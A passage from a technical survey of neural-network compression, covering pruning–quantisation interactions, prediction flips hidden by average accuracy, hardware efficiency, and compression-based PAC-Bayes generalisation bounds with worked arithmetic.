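The first row is 13% above the expected value, the largest excess that Harma and colleagues report for language models. Most of their other combinations also exceed their expected values, but usually by very little. The excess is also irregular. With 8-bit rounding, LLaMA-2-7B exceeds the expected value by 9% at 50% sparsity but not at all under the 2:4 pattern, even though that pattern does more damage on its own. In Qin's tests, the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses at 8 bits and less than the sum at 4 bits. So pruning and quantisation do interfere with each other, but with enough retraining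 the effect can be too small to notice.

This does not rule out the original claim. Harma and colleagues note that convolutional networks have fewer extreme activations than language models, which keeps rounding errors small, and that studies which quantise only the weights find little extra error. Both points apply to AlexNet. Deep compression also prunes first, fits its codebook to the remaining weights, and then retrains, which can correct errors that no longer cancel.

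### Which step should come first

Harma and colleagues got much better results by pruning before rounding. LLaMA-2-7B with 2:4 sparsity and 6-bit numbers had a perplexity of 10.68 in that order and 18.64 in the reverse order. But the training also differed. They retrained the first model at full precision after pruning and rounded it at the end, while they trained the second with rounding and pruning switched on throughout.

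In 2018, Park and colleagues compared pruning before quantisation with pruning after it, using a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Pruning first gave higher accuracy in all three comparisons, but only by 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points, which is at most six test images. Their explanation is that pruning after quantisation removes the values nearest zero and leaves part of the quantisation grid unused, whereas pruning first narrows the range the grid has to cover.

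In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the general rule and propose that the weaker compression should come first, whichever it is. They removed 5% of a language model's weights with SparseGPT and varied the number of bits. At 8 bits, quantising first lowered perplexity by only 0.001 compared with pruning first. Pruning first was better by 0.017 at 5 bits and by about 50 at 4 bits. Pruning 5% is mild and 4-bit quantisation of weights and activations is severe, so the low-bit results agree with both rules. Their main language-model tests pruned at most 30% of the weights, far less than the 89% that deep compression removed from AlexNet.

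Kim and colleagues found a more serious conflict between pruning and the weight rotations that many 4-bit quantisation methods now use. Pruning a model after rotating its weights did far more damage than pruning the same model without rotation. Quantisation also interferes with low-rank decomposition, which replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) applies the additive test to this pair and reports accuracy well below what the separate losses would predict.

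### Changes that average accuracy hides

A compressed network can keep its accuracy and still give different answers from the original. If it misclassifies a hundred images that the original got right but correctly classifies a hundred that the original got wrong, the error rate stays the same.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such changes in ResNet-50. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of compression from random variation between runs. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the average. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that among the 30 originals.

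| Compression | Top-1 accuracy | Categories affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers, ranges measured at run time | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integers, fixed ranges | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

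The test has a 5% chance of flagging a category that has not changed, so about 50 of 1,000 would be flagged by chance even if none had changed. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produces counts of 58 categories and 2,019 images. The counts for pruning 30% of the weights are therefore close to the background level, while those for 70% and 90% are far above it.

At the same accuracy, 76.46%, networks with 8-bit integer weights had more affected categories than networks with 30% of their weights pruned, 119 against 68. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation spreads its harm more evenly than pruning, but they compare the 8-bit networks with 90% pruning, which affected 637 categories and lowered accuracy by four points. Quantisation does look better for a given amount of compression, because 8-bit weights cut the file to a quarter of its size, while 30% pruning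 saves less than a third.

The affected images were hard even for the original networks, which correctly classified only 40% of the images affected at 90% pruning, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to label a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The object was hard to tell from a similar category, such as two kinds of crab, in 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Some of the changed answers therefore matter little, but others may matter more, because in a set of celebrity photographs the affected images included a disproportionate number with rare attributes.

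Pruned networks are also less accurate than the original networks on damaged images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 40% lower than the original network's on images with one kind of added noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness.

Language models show the same effect. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six ways of quantising them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20–40%. As Dutta and colleagues pruned a model more heavily with Wanda, its accuracy barely changed, but the number of flips rose steadily.

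The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-choice question has three wrong answers and only one right one, because compression changes the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly, which changes an answer only when the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices, is small. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantisation it changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. If such a model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would lose 30 of these and change about 52 of its wrong answers. If 40% of those changes landed on the right option, it would gain about 21. Accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, although about 51 answers would have switched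 between right and wrong.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average log probability the model gives the correct tokens, so a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in a test with longer written answers.

Recent work has made these changes easier to predict. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to each option, the total variation between them is

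$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

If the probabilities of two options shift from 50% and 45% to 46% and 49%, the total variation is 0.04 and the first choice changes, but the same shift from 90% and 5% would not change it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures total variation and the share of first choices that changed for 802 altered versions of language models. The share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the versions the ratio lay between 0.89 and 1.29. Someone who knows how far the probabilities have moved can therefore estimate how many choices have changed without knowing the correct answers, but not how much the changes matter.

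*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that 4-bit quantisation lowers a model's confidence mostly where it was already unsure. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested a similar prediction, made in advance, that changed answers would cluster where the margin was small. It used four image networks and several tools that convert networks to 8 bits for use on phones. The prediction held when a conversion kept the network's accuracy, but it failed for two of the networks, where some conversions changed a large share of all answers.

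Some answers change even without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures the effect of switching software, restarting it or grouping inputs differently, and compares this with the effect of 8-bit and 4-bit weights. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns its uncompressed model with other batch sizes before attributing changed answers to compression. Small samples can also miss rare changes. Finding none in 2,400 questions only shows that the true rate is probably below 0.15%.

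Counts of changed answers also matter for measuring complexity, because the compressed size is a measurement of the compressed network rather than the original. If 10% of the answers differ between the two, that size is a weak guide to the original's complexity, even when both have the same accuracy.

### Speed and energy

The timings by Han and colleagues cover pruning but not quantisation. The table gives the time per image, in microseconds, for AlexNet's largest layer, fc6.

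| Processor | One image at a time | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan X graphics processor | 541.5 → 134.8 | 19.8 → 94.6 |
| Core i7 desktop processor | 7,516 → 3,067 | 318 → 1,418 |
| Tegra K1 mobile processor | 12,437 → 2,879 | 1,664 → 4,004 |

With a single image, the processor uses each weight only once, so reading the weights takes most of the time. The original layer is 151 MB, and the Titan X read it at about 280 GB per second. The pruned layer has about 3.4 million weights, each stored with a column number. If the weight and column number take four bytes each, the total is 27 MB, which would take 97 microseconds to read at the same rate. The measured time of 134.8 microseconds is fairly close, given that scattered positions are slower to process.

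In a batch of 64 images, arithmetic matters more than memory reads, and graphics processors do arithmetic fastest on complete, regular matrices. When images arrive singly, multiplying the measured power by the time gives 85 millijoules per image for the original layer and 24 for the pruned one. In batches, the original layer needs 3.3 millijoules per image and the pruned one 14.8. Batching therefore saved more energy than pruning did. Han and colleagues reply that some uses, such as detecting pedestrians from a car, leave no time to fill a batch.

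A whole network also speeds up less than the individual layers in the table. In one object detector of the time, the fully connected layers accounted for up to 38% of the running time, so making them four times as fast would speed up the detector by a factor of 1.4 at most.

### The EIE chip

Several of the same researchers designed a chip, EIE (the "efficient inference engine"), to handle the shared weights and gap-coded positions that standard software could not. It works directly on the pruned and quantised network, which it keeps in on-chip memory. *Learning on Hardware* (2021) describes a central unit that sends only the nonzero activations to a set of small processors, because multiplying by zero adds nothing. Each processor computes with its own slice of the compressed network, and a queue in front of it holds activations until it is ready.

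*EIE* (Han, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) breaks down its chip's energy savings. Energy use falls 120-fold from reading SRAM instead of DRAM, 10-fold from sparsity, 8-fold from weight sharing and 3-fold from skipping zero activations. Together these give a factor of 28,800, close to the reported 24,000-fold advantage over a desktop processor running the uncompressed network. The chip was 189 times as fast as that processor and 13 times as fast as a graphics processor. It processed AlexNet's fully connected layers at 18,800 images per second using about 0.6 watts.

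The comparison with graphics processors again depends on batching, because EIE's speed advantage holds only for single images. According to the timings in "Deep Compression", a Titan X working in batches of 64 processes the three uncompressed layers in 34.6 microseconds per image, or about 28,900 images per second, which is faster than EIE. It still uses roughly 180 times as much energy per image as EIE, though this is far less than the 3,400-fold gap that EIE's designers report.

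### What hardware supports now

Makers of general-purpose chips have adopted low precision more readily than sparsity. Nvidia's recent processors multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, and the newest generation, Blackwell, also multiplies 4-bit ones. Their support for sparsity, introduced with the Ampere generation in 2020, requires a fixed pattern such as 2:4, so it cannot use the irregularly placed zeros that deep compression leaves. Some specialised chips can skip individual zeros. Park and colleagues mention such designs from Samsung and Tensilica, and on prototype hardware they found that each layer ran about twice as fast at 50% sparsity.

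Qin tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B retrained with the fixed 2:4 pattern on an H100 processor. With 8-bit numbers, the pattern reduced memory use from 8.5 to 6.1 GiB and increased the speed for a single user from 198 to 234 tokens per second. With 16-bit numbers, it also saved much memory but slowed the model from 136 to 115 tokens per second.

For 4-bit numbers, Blackwell uses a stricter pattern, which divides each group of eight weights into four neighbouring pairs and keeps two pairs. A large weight can therefore be removed because its neighbour is small. The multiplications run 1.4 times as fast as without sparsity, but pruning Llama-3.1-8B to this pattern without retraining raised its perplexity from 7 to 109. The ordinary 2:4 pattern, which the hardware does not offer at 4 bits, would have raised it to 22. Retraining on a billion tokens lowered perplexity to 10.2, but the model solved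 only 13% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 46% for the unpruned 4-bit model.

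## From compressed size to a guarantee on test error

Zhou and colleagues proved an upper limit on the test error of a compressed network and calculated it for three image networks. The limit depends on the network's compressed size in bits, its training error and the number of training examples.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose someone fixes a network $h$ before seeing any data and then tries it on $n$ random examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the measured error $\hat L(h)$ falls short of the true error $L(h)$ by $t$ or more:

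$$P\big(L(h)-\hat L(h)\ge t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 60,000 examples, the chance that the true error is at least one percentage point above the measured error is at most six in a million.

This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training chooses the network for how well it fits the examples. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Anyone who succeeds is no more likely than the others to guess the next ten tosses correctly. A guarantee for a trained network therefore has to limit the chance that any of the candidate networks does much better on the training examples than it would on new ones.

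The code from the earlier argument about memorisation makes this possible. Let $|h|$ be the number of bits that describe $h$ under a prefix code fixed in advance, and let $\delta$ be the total chance of failure we are willing to accept, say 5%. Allow network $h$ a failure chance of $\delta 2^{-|h|}$. By the Kraft inequality, these allowances add up to at most $\delta$ over all the networks that the code can describe. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}=\delta 2^{-|h|}$ and solving for $t$ gives

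$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds for all these networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training and compression produce. The factor $\ln 2$ converts bits to natural logarithms. At 95% confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only about 3, so the penalty depends almost entirely on the ratio of bits to examples. Cutting the description to a quarter of its length halves the penalty.

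Zhou and colleagues present the argument as a PAC-Bayes bound. The factors $2^{-|h|}$ act as a prior $\pi$ that favours short descriptions. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\rho$ over networks that comes out of training:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\,\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}.$$

For a single network this is $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, or about $|h|\ln 2$. The compressed files don't need to form a prefix code, because at most $2^l$ files have a length of $l$ bits, and the prior can first divide its probability among the lengths. If the prior gives every length up to $2^{72}$ bits equal probability, the description grows by 72 bits, which is negligible for a network of several kilobytes.

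The proof does not depend on how the network's short description was obtained. Pruning and quantisation can be arbitrarily lossy, because any accuracy they lose raises $\hat L(h)$.

### Catoni's tighter form

The square-root penalty is larger than necessary when the description is long compared with the data. It can even exceed 100%, the highest possible error rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a bound that Olivier Catoni published in 2007. The core of this bound takes a few lines to derive for a single network.

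Let $p$ be the true error of a fixed network $h$ and let $\gamma$ be any positive number. The network makes $n\hat L(h)$ mistakes on the training set. Consider the quantity $e^{-\gamma n\hat L(h)}$. Each example multiplies it by $e^{-\gamma}$ with probability $p$ and by 1 otherwise, so its average over random training sets is

$$\big(1-p(1-e^{-\gamma})\big)^n.$$

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches $1/s$ times its average with probability at most $s$. Taking $s=\delta 2^{-|h|}$, as before, and solving for $p$ gives

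$$L(h)\le\frac{1-e^{-\gamma\hat L(h)-K/n}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},\qquad K=|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta).$$

This holds for a $\gamma$ chosen in advance. Catoni's full theorem lets the user pick the best $\gamma$ afterwards if $K$ is increased slightly, by less than 1% in the cases below.

If the network makes no training mistakes, the bound is tightest as $\gamma$ grows without limit, where it becomes $1-e^{-K/n}$. This is below 100% for a description of any length. The bound is also below 100%, though sometimes only slightly, whenever the training error is below 100%, so a fairer test is whether it beats random guessing. The 44 KB version of LeNet-5 that Han and colleagues produced fails this test. The square-root form gives it a penalty of about 1.4, and Catoni's form gives an error bound of about 98%, while guessing digits at random gives an error of only 90%. For their 6.9 MB AlexNet, $K/n$ is about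 30 and the bound is practically 100%.

### Compressing LeNet-5 and MobileNet further

Zhou and colleagues pruned LeNet-5 to 1.5% of its weights with Dynamic Network Surgery. They then gave each layer a 4-bit codebook, fixed one of its values at zero for the pruned weights, and trained the other values for another 1,000 steps. The network came to 8.1 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), including the positions of the roughly 6,500 remaining weights, which works out to about 10 bits for each of them.

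They list the original size as 168.4 KiB, but LeNet-5's 431,000 weights take up 1,684 KiB at 32 bits each, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The network shrank about 208-fold, not 21-fold. The mistake does not affect the guarantee, which uses only the compressed size.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues needed a network that was already small, so they took a MobileNet with half the usual number of channels, which Google had trained. MobileNets split each convolution into a depthwise step, which filters every channel separately, and a pointwise step, which mixes the channels. They pruned only the pointwise layers and the final fully connected layer, and pruned small layers less than large ones. This removed 67% of all the weights, and the pruned network classified 60% of the validation images correctly. Codebooks of 6 bits, or 5 in the final layer, reduced the size from 5.93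 MiB to 452 KiB.

### Earning bits back with noise

Zhou and colleagues then reduce the compressed size to account for the network's tolerance to noise. They add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each kept weight every time the network runs. They also change the prior from single points to normal distributions with standard deviation $\tau$, each centred on a set of weights that the code can describe.

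The penalty is then the old one plus a correction for each kept weight. If the weight has the shared value $c_q$ from a codebook $c_1,\ldots,c_r$, the correction is

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal N(c_q,\sigma^2),\ \sum_{j=1}^{r}\mathcal N(c_j,\tau^2)\Big).$$

The sum on the right has a total of $r$ instead of 1, because the file size already includes the bits needed to choose among the $r$ values. The correction can therefore be, and usually is, negative. When the noise blurs neighbouring values into one another, several indices lead to nearly the same noisy weight, so the bound does not have to count all the bits used to specify the index.

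In a codebook with only two values, each index takes one bit. When $\sigma=\tau$, noise with a standard deviation equal to the gap between the values saves 0.84 of that bit, while noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap saves less than a tenth of a bit.

For LeNet-5, the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the range of the weights in each filter, and accuracy hardly changed. The refund was 1.88 KiB, or about 2.4 bits per kept weight, which reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. MobileNet tolerated less noise, with a standard deviation of 2% of the range in the final layer and at most 1% in the pointwise layers. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 67% to 65%, and the refund of 102 KiB reduced its effective size to 350 KiB. Zhou and colleagues chose $\tau$ for each layer by trying many values, and counted 32 bits for each choice.

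With the refund, the guarantee applies to the average error of a network with random noise in its weights, and no longer to the error of the exact network in the file.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The table gives both forms of the bound, calculated from the effective sizes. Zhou and colleagues do not give LeNet-5's training error, but a value of about 0.4% reproduces their result.

| | LeNet-5 on MNIST | MobileNet on ImageNet |
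|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 6.23 KiB | 350 KiB |
| Training examples | 60,000 | 1.28 million |
| $K/n$ | 0.59 | 1.55 |
| Training error with noise | about 0.4% (inferred) | 35% |
| Penalty in the square-root form | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Error bound, square-root form | 55% | 123% |
| Error bound, Catoni's form | 46% | 96.5% |
| Error bound reported by Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 96.5% |
| Catoni's form without the noise refund | 55% | 98.0% |

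For MobileNet the best $\gamma$ is close to 4, and the calculation is

$$\frac{1-e^{-4\times 0.35-1.55}}{1-e^{-4}}=\frac{1-0.052}{0.982}=0.965.$$

This figure requires the full 1.28 million training images; the often-quoted rounded figure of 1.2 million would give 97.1%. Zhou and colleagues also bound the top-5 error at 89%, which matches what the formula gives for a top-5 training error of 13%. The square-root form would give 101%, so the ImageNet result depends on using Catoni's form.

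These bounds are far above the real error rates, which are about 0.8% for an ordinary LeNet-5 and 40% for the pruned MobileNet. Still, random guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, so a network with an error of at most 96.5% has learned something that carries over to new images. Nobody had previously obtained a meaningful bound for ImageNet. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had obtained one for MNIST in 2017, but they had to retrain the network specifically to make the bound small.

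The ImageNet bound is probably slightly too low. Zhou and colleagues left out the biases and the normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift each channel, because they are a negligible fraction of all parameters, but they are a larger fraction of the compressed file. A half-width MobileNet has about 5,500 channels, and storing two 32-bit numbers for each would add about 43 KiB. This would raise the bound to about 97.4%, which is still better than guessing.

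They also applied the bound directly to SqueezeNet, a compact 2016 network already compressed to 0.47 MiB, without retraining it or adding noise. This gave a bound of 98.6% on test error. The bound is weaker than MobileNet's, but it applies to a single fixed network that its designers had compressed for practical reasons. SqueezeNet also classifies images more accurately than AlexNet.

Zhou and colleagues estimate how small a network's effective size would have to be to give a sharp bound. If a network classifies 90% of the ImageNet training images and 70% of the test images correctly, and its effective size is 30 KiB, Catoni's form gives an error bound of about 32%, close to the true 30%. The 30 KiB figure is less than a tenth of the size they reached with MobileNet. Later methods have produced much shorter descriptions of networks.

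### Inferring compressibility from stability

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network resists noise and calculated from this how far one could compress it. This gave them a similar bound without counting the bits in a compressed file.

In one experiment, noise was injected into the input of a single layer of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, after training on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the layer's normal input, and its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers. A network like this should also tolerate a rougher version of its weights, provided the resulting errors look like random noise.

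Their compression algorithm produces errors of that kind. Before anyone sees the data, it fixes $k$ random matrices $M_1,\ldots,M_k$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. For a weight matrix $A$ it keeps only the $k$ numbers $\langle A,M_j\rangle$, each the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and rebuilds the layer as

$$\hat A=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle A,M_j\rangle M_j.$$

The random matrices add nothing to the description, because they belong to the code agreed in advance. How large $k$ has to be depends mainly on what Arora and colleagues call the layer cushion, the largest $\mu$ for which

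$$\mu\,\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert x\rVert\le\lVert Ax\rVert$$

holds for every input $x$ that the layer receives from the training set. Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large cushion means that the layer passes on real inputs much more strongly than random noise, so fewer numbers will do.

If the compressed network $g$ has $q$ numbers with $r$ possible values each, then with high probability

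$$L(g)\le\hat L_{\text{margin}}(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right).$$

The product $q\log r$ is again a description length. The first term is the share of training examples on which the original network $f$ fails to score the right answer above all others by a chosen margin. The $O$ notation omits a constant factor.

Arora and colleagues list the effective number of parameters for several layers of VGG-19, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth:

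| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which have most of the weights, look extremely compressible, but for layers 4 and 6 the calculation gives more effective parameters than there are weights. Layer 6 alone has 3.5 million effective parameters, against 50,000 training images, so the bound on the error is far above 100%. The bound was still many orders of magnitude lower than earlier bounds based on the sizes of the weights, the best of which was about $10^{15}$ for the same network. It also kept falling late in training, when the training error was already almost zero and the test error was still improving.

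Arora and colleagues identify a property that would make a network compressible, but they do not get a usable percentage bound on test error. Zhou and colleagues get one by running a compressor, without explaining why pruning works so well on trained networks. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, raise this problem for compression bounds in general, noting that the bounds still depend on the scale of the network and that it is unclear when networks compress efficiently.

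### From the compressed network back to the original

The main objection to these bounds, as Arora and colleagues point out, is that they cover the compressed network $g$ and not the original trained network $f$. This makes no difference to a company that ships the compressed version, but it matters for explaining why large networks do well on new data, because that requires a guarantee for $f$.

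Whenever $f$ gets an example wrong, either $g$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$L(f)\le L(g)+P\big(f(x)\ne g(x)\big).$$

The last term is the difficult one because it concerns new inputs. The two networks may agree on nearly all training inputs, but training fitted $f$ to those inputs, so the networks may agree less often on new ones. A limit that holds for every $f$ that training might have produced would solve this, but it would depend on the complexity of the large network, which compression was supposed to avoid.

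Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, reduce this cost with a tool called local Rademacher complexity. Ordinary Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. The local version admits only functions that are already small. Applied to the differences $f-g$, it covers only pairs of networks with similar outputs, which is a much smaller family. In simplified form, their result is

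$$\Psi(f)\le\hat\Psi(f)+O\!\left(R(G)+\frac{\lVert f-g\rVert_n}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Psi$ and $\hat\Psi$ are the true and training loss, $R(G)$ is the complexity of the family of compressed networks, and $\lVert f-g\rVert_n$ is the typical difference between the two networks' outputs on the training inputs. Bounds for the compressed network usually include that difference in full. Here it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or 245 for 60,000 examples.

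But nobody can turn this into a percentage, because the theorem contains a constant of unknown size. The theorem also applies only to a loss that changes gradually with the network's output, which rules out a plain count of errors. The simplified form leaves out the complexity of the differences $f-g$, which is small only if the original network is fairly simple. In their main examples, Suzuki and colleagues assume that a few directions account for most of each weight matrix. The bound then grows with the number of neurons instead of the much larger number of weights. They add that it is not obvious how to convert the bound of Zhou and colleagues in this way.

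Arora's bound is easier to carry over to the original network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same random compression, but requires it to preserve the output at any given input where the network is stable, whether or not that input is in the training set. The original and compressed networks then behave alike on most new inputs. The paper's bound on the original network is also tighter in one respect. If every training example clears the margin, the penalty is proportional to $\Delta$, the description length divided by the number of examples, instead of Arora and colleagues' $\sqrt\Delta$, so a $\Delta$ of 0.01 contributes 0.01 instead of 0.1. The constants are again unspecified, and the network has to satisfy a smoothness condition at every training example.

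Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, use the fact that two networks can be compared without labels. They train a simpler network to imitate the original (distillation) and measure how much the two differ on artificial inputs, which a computer can generate in any quantity. The simpler network's bound then also applies to the original. This works only if the artificial inputs cover every region where real ones occur. Half of them are uniform random noise and half are training inputs with noise added, and the proof assumes that the density of real data varies smoothly. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, distillation lowered a standard bound by a factor of about $10^{10}$ with hardly any change in the outputs, but the bound started near $10^{15}$, so its value was still too large to guarantee anything about test error.

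### A computable guarantee for the original

Zhou and colleagues had obtained error bounds that were actual percentages, and Bazinet and colleagues do the same for networks that have not been compressed. They train a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. They then run both networks on $m$ inputs not used to train either one, and count the disagreements, $k$. The upper limit on the true rate of disagreement is the largest $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer disagreements is at least $\delta$. For example, with 10,000 inputs, no disagreements and 99% confidence, the limit is 0.05%. Adding this limit to the surrogate's error bound gives a bound for the original network. All the constants are known, and the original can be of any kind.

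They tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Compressed surrogate, test error | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Compressed surrogate, error bound | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Original, bound from the compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
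| Original, bound from a surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

For comparison, an existing method that also leaves the original network unchanged gave test error bounds of 87% and 91%, which is about the error of random guessing.

Compression plays a smaller part in these results than the compressed sizes suggest. The surrogates take up only 30 to 40 bytes because the count leaves out most of the network. Bazinet and colleagues first trained a full network on part of the training data, 20% for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. They then treated that network as fixed in advance and compressed only a small adjustment learned from the rest of the data. The bound is still valid because it uses only the remaining data. But on CIFAR-10 the adjustment improved the network little, if at all, so most of the guarantee comes from testing an already trained network on data it had not seen.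 The last row of the table, which gives the best bound on both datasets, involves no compression. Its surrogate was trained on a random part of the training data and tested on the rest.

The method also needs fresh inputs. After setting aside validation data, Bazinet and colleagues reserved 20% of the remainder, about 10,800 images for MNIST, for counting disagreements. If those images had labels, one could test the original network on them directly. With 50 mistakes in 10,000 images, the same binomial calculation would give an error bound of about 0.7%, far better than 3.45%. Using a surrogate is therefore worthwhile mainly when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

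Counting how often the original and compressed networks disagree is useful even when neither has a guarantee on its own error. Bazinet and colleagues trained two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, then quantised them. For each model, the better 4-bit version had a disagreement bound of about 2%. The error rates of the original and the 4-bit model should therefore differ by at most about two percentage points on new reviews from the same source, whatever those error rates are.

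## Shorter descriptions and tighter guarantees

Zhou and colleagues obtained their 46% bound with a pruned LeNet-5 that took about 10 bits per remaining weight, four for its value and most of the others for its position. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses no pruning, so it has no positions to record. Its description of LeNet-5 takes 0.38 KiB instead of 6.23 KiB, and the error bound on MNIST drops to 11.6%.

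### Training in a random subspace

Take a network with $D$ weights. Before training, Lotfi and colleagues fix random starting values $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is far smaller than $D$. Training adjusts only a list $w$ of $d$ numbers, and the weights of the network are

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

Changing one number in $w$ changes all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. Anyone with the seed of the random-number generator can rebuild $\theta_0$ and $P$. The seed is part of the code agreed in advance, so the description only has to contain $w$.

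In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues used random subspace training to measure how hard a task is by finding the smallest subspace dimension $d$ at which a network can still fit its training data. Lotfi and colleagues turned this training method into a compression method. A smaller $d$ shortens the description but a larger one lowers the training error, so they try several values and keep the one with the lowest bound.

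The matrix $P$ can be very large, with 500 million entries for 500,000 weights and $d=1{,}000$. Lotfi and colleagues build it from two random matrices, each roughly 707 by 32, by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (a Kronecker product). Networks train almost equally well with this matrix and with a fully random one.

### Learning the allowed values, and counting the bits

The next step rounds each number $w_i$ to the nearest of $L$ allowed values $c_1,\ldots,c_L$. A small change in $w_i$ usually leaves the rounded value $\hat w_i$ where it was, so the true slope is zero and training would stall. The straight-through estimator calculates the slopes as if rounding did nothing:

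$$\frac{\partial\hat w_i}{\partial w_i}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial\hat w_i}{\partial c_k}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } w_i \text{ rounds to } c_k\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network still makes its predictions with the rounded numbers. Under the first rule, the unrounded numbers keep changing, so they can move from one group to another. If the allowed values are 0.2 and 0.4, a number at 0.29 rounds to 0.2, but adding 0.02 takes it past the midpoint of 0.3, and it then rounds to 0.4. Han and colleagues used the second rule to retrain the shared values in deep compression, where numbers can't change groups.

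Arithmetic coding then stores the rounded numbers. If $H$ is the entropy of the allowed values, based on how often each occurs in $w$, the total length is at most

$$\lceil d\,H\rceil+L\,\big(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil\big)+2\ \text{bits}.$$

The first term and the final 2 bits cover the coded numbers. Each allowed value also takes 16 bits to store, plus $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ bits for its frequency, which the decoder needs to reverse the arithmetic coding.

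Suppose $d=1{,}000$ and $L=8$. Two of the allowed values occur 250 times each, two occur 125 times each, and the other four occur 62 or 63 times each. The entropy is 2.75 bits per number, so the coded numbers take 2,750 bits. The codebook and frequencies take $8\times(16+10)=208$ bits, and the total is 2,960 bits, or 370 bytes. If all eight values were equally common, the total would be 3,210 bits.

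A prefix code must also mark where the description ends. Zhou and colleagues allowed a fixed 72 bits for this. Lotfi and colleagues allow $2\log_2$ of the length, which is about 23 bits here. They also drop the deduction for noise, because its calculation assumes that every index takes the same number of bits.

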